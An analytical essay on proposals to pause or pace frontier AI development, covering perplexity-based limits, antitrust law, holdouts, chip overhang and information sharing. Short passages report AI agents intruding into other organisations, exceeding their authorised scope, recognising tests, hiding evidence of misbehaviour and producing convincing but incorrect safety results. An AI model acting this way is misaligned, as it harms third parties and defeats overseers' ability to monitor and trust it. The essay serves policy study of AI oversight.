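On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on a level of capability that none would exceed until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he expects AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that capabilities might then improve faster than monitoring and safety.

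Eight days later, OpenAI proposed shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, published under the names of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It describes human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Development would stop at agreed capability thresholds and resume only once the ability to monitor models had improved.

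In Alaga and Schuett's plan, developers stop after a test has revealed a danger. OpenAI's limit would stop them whether or not anyone had found a dangerous ability. That is useful if tests are unreliable, and Pachocki expects them to become less reliable as models get better at recognising them. He also expects it to become harder to monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and he gives a successor to that method as an example of an achievement that would allow developers to pass the limit.

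#### How perplexity works

Pachocki wants to base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. During the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. To measure its perplexity, researchers give it text that it hasn't seen and record the probability pᵢ that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens, the log-perplexity is

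L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and the perplexity is e to the power L. Lower values mean better predictions.

OpenAI has published its own scores. Pachocki reports that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects more "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model scoring 0.76 gives the correct token a probability of about 47% on average (a geometric mean), and a model scoring 0.69 gives it about 50%. A limit shared by all developers would therefore have to depend on very small differences in measured scores.

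Perplexity is appealing as a basis for limits because no one has to guess which ability will turn out to be dangerous. It also doesn't depend on how much computing power a developer used, so a developer couldn't get a more capable model under the limit by training more efficiently. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, called it a natural measure to track and to build limits around.

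#### What the score leaves out

Mint's *Explained* lists four problems with perplexity that Pachocki himself names. One is that developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes this worse. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000 (the sum of −ln pᵢ over all its tokens). If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 0.77 and 0.63. With a limit of 0.70, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue, although their models are equally good.

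Developers could solve that part of the problem by dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested this. He also showed that companies can already compare some models. Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI, and with OpenAI's permission it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But the more companies have the test text, the greater the risk that it ends up in someone's training data, and a model trained on it will predict it too well.

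A second problem is that perplexity doesn't measure any task people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 could therefore be far too strict or far too loose, and developers would find out only by approaching it.

Third, perplexity doesn't measure most of what happens after pretraining. Models that reason step by step before they answer are much more capable, but the reasoning doesn't improve their score. As thezvi observes, GPT-5.2 scored little better by OpenAI's own figures than GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost three years earlier. An agreement among developers in 2023 to stop just beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted most of the progress OpenAI made up to late 2025. The comparison is uncertain, because OpenAI changed how it divides text between the two releases and tested on a small amount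 of text.

The fourth problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor. Some text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a log-perplexity above zero. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 removes 10% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.50, but 20% if it is 0.60. Pachocki expects progress on the measure to slow as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. If so, limits at equal intervals would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

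Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements. For example, a developer could be required to stop when its model reached either a minimum log-perplexity or a maximum score on tests of dangerous abilities. This would deal with reasoning models better than perplexity alone, but it would bring back the difficulties of choosing tests and judging their results.

Developers have not yet agreed on any of this. OpenAI has said that technical work inside individual companies won't be enough and that the industry needs shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to accept one.

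Anthropic may not have been free to publish comparable scores when OpenAI did. It had recently sold shares to the public, and thezvi notes that US securities rules restricted what it could say until 14 December. In its filing for the sale, Anthropic also told investors that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A company can hardly tell investors this and also promise its rivals a pause.

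### When competitors agree to stop

If developers agreed on answers to all these questions and wrote them down, the document could be used in the United States as evidence of an illegal conspiracy. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade".

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means the companies can't defend the agreement by showing that it had good effects. For example, if three steelmakers agree to close a furnace each to make steel scarcer, a court won't consider whether they had a good reason.

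A shared pause resembles an illegal limit on output in form, because competitors agree to stop developing and selling products. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, which said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits because they are so likely to harm competition. That case concerned television rights to college football, and the Court made an exception by applying the rule of reason, because a sports league can't exist without some common rules. It still found the restriction illegal.

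Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on which version of Alaga and Schuett's plan developers choose. Voluntary pausing carries little risk, because a company may decide for itself to stop and Section 1 requires an agreement. A formal pausing agreement carries the most risk, because the companies would be promising one another to supply less.

The mutual auditor falls in between. Each company signs only with the auditor, so no contract connects it to its rivals. But when one company's model fails, the others still have to stop work, and a court might conclude that the separate contracts amount to a single agreement. Alaga and Schuett thought separate contracts with a third party would avoid the problem, though they stress that they aren't experts in antitrust law. Felstead considers the auditor model easier to defend than a formal agreement, but not safe. If the law required the pause, the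 antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring.

#### The evidence in the contract

Developers can't easily avoid this risk by designing the agreement better. A shared pause holds if companies commit to it, tell one another about failed tests, check that the others have stopped and punish those that haven't. Each would also help a plaintiff. The commitment shows an agreement exists. The duty to notify shows that one company's test result limits what another may sell. Inspection records show that the companies followed the agreement, and the penalties show that they meant it to be binding.

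Removing these features would reduce the companies' legal risk, but it would also make each company less confident that the others would pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, at some levels of danger each firm slows down only if it expects the other to do the same. A company has much more reason to expect its rivals to stop if they have signed an agreement than if it only hopes they will.

Developers may be able to adopt similar limits without making an agreement. Under American law, companies don't form an agreement merely by watching one another and acting alike. OpenAI could announce its own limit, publish its scores and say that it will reconsider if others exceed that limit. Anthropic could then decide to do the same. But courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, such as earlier private discussions between executives about common limits. Pachocki's proposal also goes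 beyond parallel announcements, because he wants developers to commit to the limits.

#### Whether safety is a defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. The most troublesome precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so the society couldn't defend its ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its profession.

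Developers who agreed to a pause would be making much the same argument, but they could argue that customers would bear less of the harm. A client who hires a cheap engineer has chosen the price and can ask about the quality, although other people may also use the bridge. An AI catastrophe would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developer, and no customer's choice could protect them. Felstead thinks a court might for this reason be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only after a failed test.

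A company's lawyers, however, have to advise it before any court has ruled. Even if the Justice Department decided not to prosecute, state attorneys general and customers could still sue, and customers can claim three times their losses. A case might last for years. Felstead argues that the prospect of such lawsuits discourages companies from cooperating on safety even when doing so would probably be legal.

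#### European law

European competition law raises a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. A pause could limit both. Companies that violate Article 101 can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

The same article allows an exception for an agreement that improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions, and leaves competition in a substantial part of the market. Unlike the American precedents, this at least gives developers a list of things to prove. The last condition would be hard to meet, since a pause works best when every frontier developer joins it. The developers could argue that they would still compete on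 the price and service of models already on sale.

### Making a pause lawful

The quickest remedy would be guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In 2026 they opened a joint public inquiry into whether to issue new ones, and in several submissions, respondents asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety. When Felstead described the inquiry at the end of June, new guidelines were still a possibility. He wants the agencies to explain in any new guidelines when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason.

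Such guidance would make a federal case less likely and might influence judges. But it wouldn't bind the states or private plaintiffs, so a cautious lawyer could still advise against signing.

A law that required developers to stop at specified thresholds would protect them much better, and Felstead calls it the cleanest solution. In June he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one. Amodei has since published his own proposals for legislation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Altman mentioned when he endorsed Pachocki's proposal, is no substitute because it is voluntary, so a company that stopped work under it couldn't say that the law required it to.

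Congress could also leave the pause voluntary and exempt it from antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett note that other industries have received exemptions on matters of public importance.

The argument against a broad exemption is that a pause could be very profitable. Developers spend enormous sums to avoid falling behind. If they all stopped together, they could save much of that money, keep selling their present models and face less pressure to cut prices. In Gan's model of three racing labs, the limit on research that maximised the labs' combined earnings also reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. A cartel would likewise choose a limit that maximised its members' combined earnings. A regulator therefore can't tell from the size of the companies' profits whether they stopped for safety or for money.

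A pause could also protect leading developers from newcomers, particularly if those developers helped write the tests everyone else must pass. OpenAI's own post of 30 November says that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". Felstead wants developers to be able to cooperate but opposes a general exemption. He thinks the industry is concentrated enough to deserve continued suspicion, and that any protection should be narrow, with conditions to stop companies from using safety as a cover for collusion.

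Such conditions might forbid any discussion of prices or customers, require the companies to publish the test result that started the pause, and let someone with no financial interest in the outcome decide when to end it. The protection could also expire after a fixed period unless a public authority renewed it. Companies that wanted a pause for safety reasons would lose little by accepting these terms, but a cartel would find it harder to keep prices up if it had to justify the pause publicly every few months.

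## How much time would coordination buy, and would the delay reduce the risk?

Even if the leading developers make a lawful agreement to slow down and all keep it, how much time they gain depends on the developers who haven't joined, since one of those could still reach a dangerous capability first. Whether the extra time reduces the risk depends on how much researchers learn during it and how dangerous existing models already are.

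### The limit that holdouts set

Let m be the number of months the leaders would need, at full speed, to reach some capability. If they slow to a fraction v of full speed, they need m/v months. Holdouts who trail by L months and keep their pace need m + L months. The capability exists as soon as either group reaches it, so the delay is

min(m/v, m + L) − m = min(m(1/v − 1), L).

However slowly the leaders go, the delay can't exceed L. At half speed it is m or L, whichever is smaller.

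| Months away at full speed | Leaders at half speed arrive after | Delay if holdouts trail by 4 months | Delay if holdouts trail by 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 6 | 12 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 12 | 24 months | 4 months | 9 months |
| 24 | 48 months | 4 months | 9 months |

If the leaders slow to half speed, holdouts who start four months behind catch up after eight months, and those who start nine months behind catch up after 18. If the leaders stop completely, the holdouts catch up in four or nine months instead. Slowing down more uses up the lead sooner without increasing the maximum delay.

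Half speed may be less drastic than it sounds. Anthropic now develops its systems twice as quickly as it did last year, according to a group cited in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), so halving its speed would return it to last year's pace.

The leaders can avoid being passed by returning to full speed once the holdouts catch up. They keep the L months of delay but have no lead left for another slowdown. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks American companies would still be in a strong position then. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The American lab could then match the Chinese lab's research with less than a third of its own computing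 power and put much of the rest into safety, as long as it kept its advantage in chips.

### Holdouts who copy

The limit assumes that holdouts keep their pace whatever the leaders do. But many of them partly depend on the leaders, for instance through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save energy. They can also adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training materials a few months after those companies did, for much less.

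A holdout that only copied the leaders would never overtake them, so it would not limit the delay. Most real holdouts also do their own research. Suppose a group of them trails by seven months and loses a quarter of its speed when the leaders slow to half. To reach a capability that was 12 months away for the leaders, the group would need about 25 months, compared with 19 at full speed. The leaders would get there first, after 24 months, so the capability would arrive 12 months late, compared with seven if the holdouts had kept their full speed.

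Holding back finished models has a different effect from slowing research. ChinaTalk supposes that copying American models gives Chinese developers about six months of progress. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to copy, and the balance between the two countries might hardly change. Meanwhile, capabilities inside the American companies could keep growing. A release delay can therefore preserve the American lead, whereas slowing research reduces it. *America First* suggests that slowing American developers would probably slow open models in other countries too, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

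Coordination would buy less time if people or secrets moved to the holdouts. Engineers who leave a paused company for one that is still building take their knowledge with them. Parrack warns that a rival could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights or the methods behind it. If theft cut the holdouts' lag from nine months to two, leaders working at half speed would have four months instead of 18 before the holdouts caught up.

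### How far behind the holdouts are

If one leading American company stayed outside an agreement, L could be close to four, since Amodei thinks these companies are often only a few months apart. If the agreement covered all the leading American companies, L would depend mainly on how far behind Chinese developers are.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that the gap was "several months or more". Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before that, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months, which makes L about nine months.

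Estimates of the lag without copying are less certain. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese labs. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation lets Chinese labs close half of that gap. Parrack puts the American advantage in computing power at 9 to 1. If equal gains in capability require multiplying computing power by the same factor each time, that ratio would imply a lead of about 10 months, though the two ratios may not count the same chips. There is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps.

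If the United States slowed down and China didn't agree to, the limit on the delay would therefore be between seven months and a little over a year. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which is at or beyond the top of that range. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Amodei's view that Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. He wants to restrict chip sales, stop smuggling and protect model weights, and thinks this could widen the lead over the next three to five years. Anthropic has described a future in which similar measures produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, according to The Decoder. That would be enough for the delay he wants, but it might come too late if his September forecast of an internet takeover by agents within six to 12 months is right.

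The gap also varies by ability. ChinaTalk finds that China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, where models write and test software over many steps, and appears to have copied most there. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers, and Anthropic's early evidence suggests that such defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. But customers still see the code a model writes and most of the tools it uses, and copiers can check that code by running it. AI research and hacking both rely heavily on coding, so holdouts may lag least in the abilities that developers most want to delay.

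### When waiting lowers the risk

Time gained this way helps only if the danger falls while developers wait. The model in which Gan compares racing labs with labs under a common rule includes an equation for this. It covers the takeoff period, during which capability F rises from 0 to 1. At any moment the hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first term, h, is the state hazard, which comes from having models of a given capability in use and accumulates month by month. The second is the step hazard, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on k, the danger per unit of capability gained, and on dF/dt, how fast capability grows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each addition to it reduces both hazards from then on.

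Slowing down doesn't by itself reduce the step hazard. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), explains that this hazard depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. Developers who take 36 months instead of 18 still train the same series of stronger models, and people are exposed to each one for twice as long. If researchers learnt nothing in the extra time, the delay would only add exposure.

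For a pause, the condition is simple. Let σ be the safety knowledge that researchers gain per month and H the total hazard still ahead. One month of waiting reduces the hazard ahead by about σH and adds one month of danger from the models already in use. Waiting lowers the total risk when

σH > h,

where h is that monthly danger, given what researchers know at the time.

Gan sets σ at 0.086, so a year of research cuts the future hazard to about 36% of what it was. The table applies his formulas to one-year pauses starting at different points in an 18-month takeoff, assuming computing power doesn't grow during the pause.

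| Pause begins | Monthly hazard from models in use | Chance of catastrophe from then on, without the pause | With the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2% | 75% | 40% |
| After 15 months | 5% | 65% | 53% |
| After 17 months | 18% | 48% | 80% |

The same pause prevents many catastrophes at the start but increases their number near the end. Its effect reverses after about 16 months, because the models in use are by then so dangerous that using them for another year adds more risk than researchers' progress removes.

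This is a problem for any plan that waits for a dangerous test result before stopping, as Alaga and Schuett's does. If the result comes late, developers would need to apply the plan's restrictions on models already in use as well as halt training. In the last row, the pause would lower the risk if developers could cut the monthly danger from those models by about 70%.

The 40% in the first row, like the 75%, comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan chose σ to reproduce it. The other rows also depend on his assumptions about how steeply the danger rises and how much of it comes from models in use, and changing that share would move the turning point.

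The same formulas can be used to estimate how much a pause might reduce the risk if it lasted only until holdouts caught up. If the leaders used their whole lead to pause at the start, a four-month lead would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 63%, and a nine-month lead would lower it to about 48%. Both figures assume that whoever moves ahead after the pause uses what the researchers have learnt. A holdout that reaches the frontier without that knowledge poses the original danger, so leaders who expect a holdout to catch up have a reason to publish their safety research.

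The value of any delay depends most on σ, the rate at which researchers learn. Gan writes in the companion paper that nobody has measured σ. To show its effect, he varies it while keeping the underlying dangers the same. If researchers learn at three quarters of the assumed rate, the chance of catastrophe is 86% at full speed and 60% with a year's pause at the start. If they learn twice as fast as assumed, the figures are 32% and 6%.

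### What researchers would do with the time

*The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who wants much better ways to see inside models, a well-funded group of experienced outside auditors, stronger methods for controlling models, and thorough investigations of individual incidents. He would also put great effort into automating alignment research, having AI systems do much of the work of making AI systems safe.

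Others want time for preparations outside the laboratory. After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman said that developers might have to pace AI so that society can "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Parrack wants American labs to use the time to protect themselves against foreign spies. If they succeeded, the holdouts would find it harder to catch up, so the labs would lose less of their lead by waiting.

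There is some evidence that work on current models brings results. OpenAI says that testers who try to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised target, although Astra's successor then exceeded its scope. Each result shows progress on a particular test of a known problem. Gan's σ requires more general knowledge that also makes later, stronger models safer.

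Automated alignment research could raise σ a great deal, because thousands of copies of a model could work on the problem at once. It would also make the estimate harder to trust, because people would still have to check the work and, as in Cotra's story, a model might learn to produce results that are convincing rather than correct. Researchers could safely hand over problems whose solutions are easy to verify, but it is not easy to verify whether a system is hiding its goals.

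Parrack also expects a slower pace to prevent setbacks. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. OpenAI also notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If careful development avoids such setbacks, it may be little or no slower overall. It would then provide little extra calendar time, and the benefit would come from spending months on prevention instead of repairs.

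#### Why not in 2023?

Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do during it. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says today's models offer far more insight into what can go wrong.

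On its own, this argument would always favour waiting a little longer before slowing down, since next year's models will reveal more than this year's. But in Gan's equation, stronger models have two effects. They may make a month of research more productive, which raises σ, but they are also more dangerous, which raises h. The best time to slow down is when researchers can learn something from the models and the danger is still tolerable.

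The argument also applies less well to work that doesn't involve experiments on models. In 2023, companies could have begun training auditors, securing their model weights and agreeing on rules, but all three were still unfinished in 2026. An earlier pause might have got this work started sooner, or might equally have passed without anyone starting, since few people then had seen an AI system do anything alarming.

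Samuel Hammond, a policy writer also quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks the chance to learn between models is disappearing. Until recently, each new model took months of human work, which gave researchers time to examine the previous one. He expects that once AI systems do all the research, there will be at least one improvement as large as that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 every 24 hours. He proposes that developers agree on gaps between such improvements. His forecast is extreme, but gaps would be useful even if each improvement took a month.

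### Chips that pile up during a pause

A common objection to pausing is that factories would keep making chips, so developers would resume with far more computing power than before and might make up the lost time in a sudden jump. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the growth in the world's supply of computing power for AI at a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022. That is about ten doublings in less than four and a half years, slightly faster than the doubling every six months that Gan assumes.

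In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff delays its end by only about five months, because computing power quadruples during the pause. Four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast, so research resumes at twice its former speed. The labs finish the takeoff after about 23 months, compared with 18 months without a pause and 30 months if the supply of chips had not grown.

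The pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 52%. With a fixed supply of chips, the chance would fall to 40%, so the extra chips remove about a third of the benefit. The rest remains because researchers have done a year's work on safety by the time the most dangerous models appear.

Slowing development loses some of the expected delay in the same way. When Gan halves the share of computing power that goes into capability research, from 50% to 25%, the takeoff lasts 22 months instead of 18. An agreement that limits only the share will therefore slow progress less than its wording suggests. A fixed limit on the amount of computing power used for research would hold better as the supply grows.

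The jump could be smaller than Gan's figures imply. He assumes that safety research doesn't speed up as the supply of chips grows, but researchers could use some of the new chips for larger experiments. The supply may also grow more slowly than he assumes. Much of the growth since 2022 came from factories that already made chips for video games and could easily switch to AI, as Second Thoughts explains, and some of these advantages will run out. But if companies expect a pause to be short, they have good reason to keep buying chips during it.

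### The people who would die waiting

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learnt to cure only a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay would mean more deaths from these diseases.

About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over eight billion. If advanced AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.7% of the people now alive, which is an upper bound on the lives lost by waiting. A year's delay that lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points would therefore save more lives than it lost. In Gan's main scenario, a year's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 23 points even after allowing for the extra chips. Not every loss of control would kill everyone, but that reduction is more than 30 times the threshold.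 For someone who puts the total risk at 1% and expects research to remove a third of it, the reduction is only about 0.3 points, and the pause would lose more lives than it saved.

The real loss is probably well below 0.7%, because even a very capable AI would need years to develop treatments and get them to patients. Under most proposals, people could also keep using the models they have. Parrack defines pacing as slower research while companies continue to deploy AI, so a hospital could still use current models to search for drugs. Dean Ball, who signed the employees' statement, has in mind a temporary slowdown in which progress would still be much faster than it is today. But patients would still have to wait for any discovery that only the next generation of models could make.

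## What must developers know about one another for restraint to hold?

A developer will accept the disadvantages of waiting only if it believes its rivals are waiting too. It can't judge that from their products, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Developers who want to hold back together therefore have to tell one another something about their work, or let an outsider inspect it. Some of this information helps a rival correct its systems, but some mainly helps it build stronger ones.

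### Warnings, methods, levels and proof

| Information | What a rival can do with it | Does it help the rival go faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Look for the same fault in its own systems and change its tests or permissions | Usually very little |
| Safety methods | Apply the same fix to its own models | Sometimes, because a more reliable agent is also a better product |
| Capability levels | Judge how near the danger is, and whether it is ahead or behind | A score gives little technical help but may make the rival hurry; an explanation of the score could help a great deal |
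| Proof that a promise is kept | Keep its own promise without fear that others are secretly racing | Little, if whoever checks keeps technical details private |

Of the information developers could share, incident reports improve safety the most while accelerating AI development the least. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found Claude's intrusions into other organisations. The disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look but very little information about training a stronger model.

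A company can only report what it has noticed, though. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their misbehaviour. It wants companies to protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as any other critical security system.

It is important to distinguish how capable a model is from how its developer made it that capable. Rivals can learn from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is speeding up, but they can learn little about how. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that explaining the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*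 (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

### Why race models disagree about information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that a race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities. In the versions of their model described earlier, teams know either nobody's capability or only their own. In a third version, every team knows the capabilities of all the teams.

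As before, a team's score is its capability minus its precautions s, the highest score wins, and the winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Suppose the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its own precautions below s − Δ, so winning is worth almost s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The second team will gamble unless

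s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

With open information, the leader can therefore set its precautions, s, no higher than Δ/e. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, s is at most 0.4 and the chance of disaster is at least 60%. The danger falls as the lead grows, and with a lead of 0.5 or more the leader can take full precautions, which make the race safe.

The table gives the average chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5, assuming that a leader who knows its lead takes all the precautions it can while still winning. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ, so precautions reduce a team's score by a larger proportion when μ is small.

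| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 6 | Five teams, μ = 6 | Two teams, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own | 2.1% | 0.5% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 8.1% | 19% | 42% |

In all three columns, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Such a team has a fair chance of winning anyway, so it has a lot to lose by being careless. But in the last column, teams that already know their own capability become safer when they also learn their rival's, because some of them find that they have a comfortable lead. So even in this model, the effect of extra information depends on the race. Fudenberg and Koh note that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager have since studied how uncertainty about rivals' unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

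Teams in this model choose their precautions only once. A team that learns its rival is close can therefore take fewer precautions, but it can't wait to see what the rival does, retaliate, or offer to slow down.

In the main version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees the other's capability at every moment, so neither can break away from a shared pace unnoticed. Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag during which a firm's new capabilities stay hidden. A longer lag makes the shared pace harder to sustain because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

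If the rival advances at a fraction g of full speed while the cheat advances at full speed, the cheat gains (1 − g) months of full-speed progress for every month it stays hidden. If the rival moves at half speed and the cheating goes undetected for six months, the cheat gains a three-month lead. In the earlier example, where a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate of 0.3 a year, that lead would raise the cheat's profits by about 8% once it deployed the new model. Detection after one month would limit the gain to a little over 1%. Reporting capabilities sooner therefore removes most of the temptation to cheat, even if the penalty stays the same.

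In Fudenberg and Koh's version with a lag, a hidden model creates no risk until its developer deploys it. The Hugging Face agents did damage while they were hidden, so in practice a lag can conceal danger as well as a developer's lead over its rivals.

Anthropic has had such a lag. It finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had still not released in early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, that anyone who looked only at public models could still have claimed that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included. METR published on 5 November using data that ran to late October, so a lag can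 shrink to weeks if a developer lets outsiders look.

Gan reaches a still more favourable result for openness, but about a different kind of information, capability findings. He supposes that every lab publishes its findings as soon as it has them, so that all labs work from one shared frontier. No lab can then get ahead, which ends the contest for the prize. Each lab's research also moves every other lab's frontier, so each bears all the extra hazard it creates. The labs therefore slow to the pace that a common rule would set, even without the rule.

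This works only if labs publish everything immediately. Gan points out that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. The last problem could be serious for an agreement among American developers, who can't delay for longer than their lead over outsiders. Publishing every finding would shrink that lead towards zero.

These models disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about what developers learn and how they can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close a rival is when their only useful response is to cut precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn this in time to respond in kind. In Gan's model, labs receive the rival's discovery itself. Developers who have agreed to pace one another are most like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, and they would benefit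 from frequent reports on one another's capabilities. Developers with no agreement have more reason to worry about the close race in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because news that a rival has nearly caught up could make both of them hurry.

### What companies already tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities in frontier AI. The agreement covers warnings and some information about capability levels, but it doesn't commit anyone to slow down, so members have no such promise to verify.

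Members exchange this information privately, so outsiders can't tell how often they use the agreement or whether a warning has ever led a rival to change a model. The agreement's one visible test isn't encouraging, because Google, a Forum member, didn't make Gemini's May intrusions public until September. But it may have warned other members before then, or it may not have understood what had happened.

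When developers must report incidents by law, they report to governments first. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. The office keeps individual reports confidential and is due to publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. These may help lawmakers see a pattern, but they would come too late for a rival developer to stop a test already under way. To warn the rival in time, the office or the reporting developer would have to pass on technical details within days.

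Companies have also tested one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Anthropic found some OpenAI models too willing to help with misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer factual questions when it was unsure. Each company's models were thus tested by a competitor with no reason to be lenient. But neither company saw the other's unreleased models, which would account for most of any hidden lead.

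An outside evaluator can learn more without showing one rival another's secrets. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, in 2026, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with access to the models' written reasoning. It also read non-public evidence about whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the companies. It then wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public evidence it could publish. A developer could learn from this whether a problem was common across the industry, but it would learn less about a particular rival that withheld evidence.

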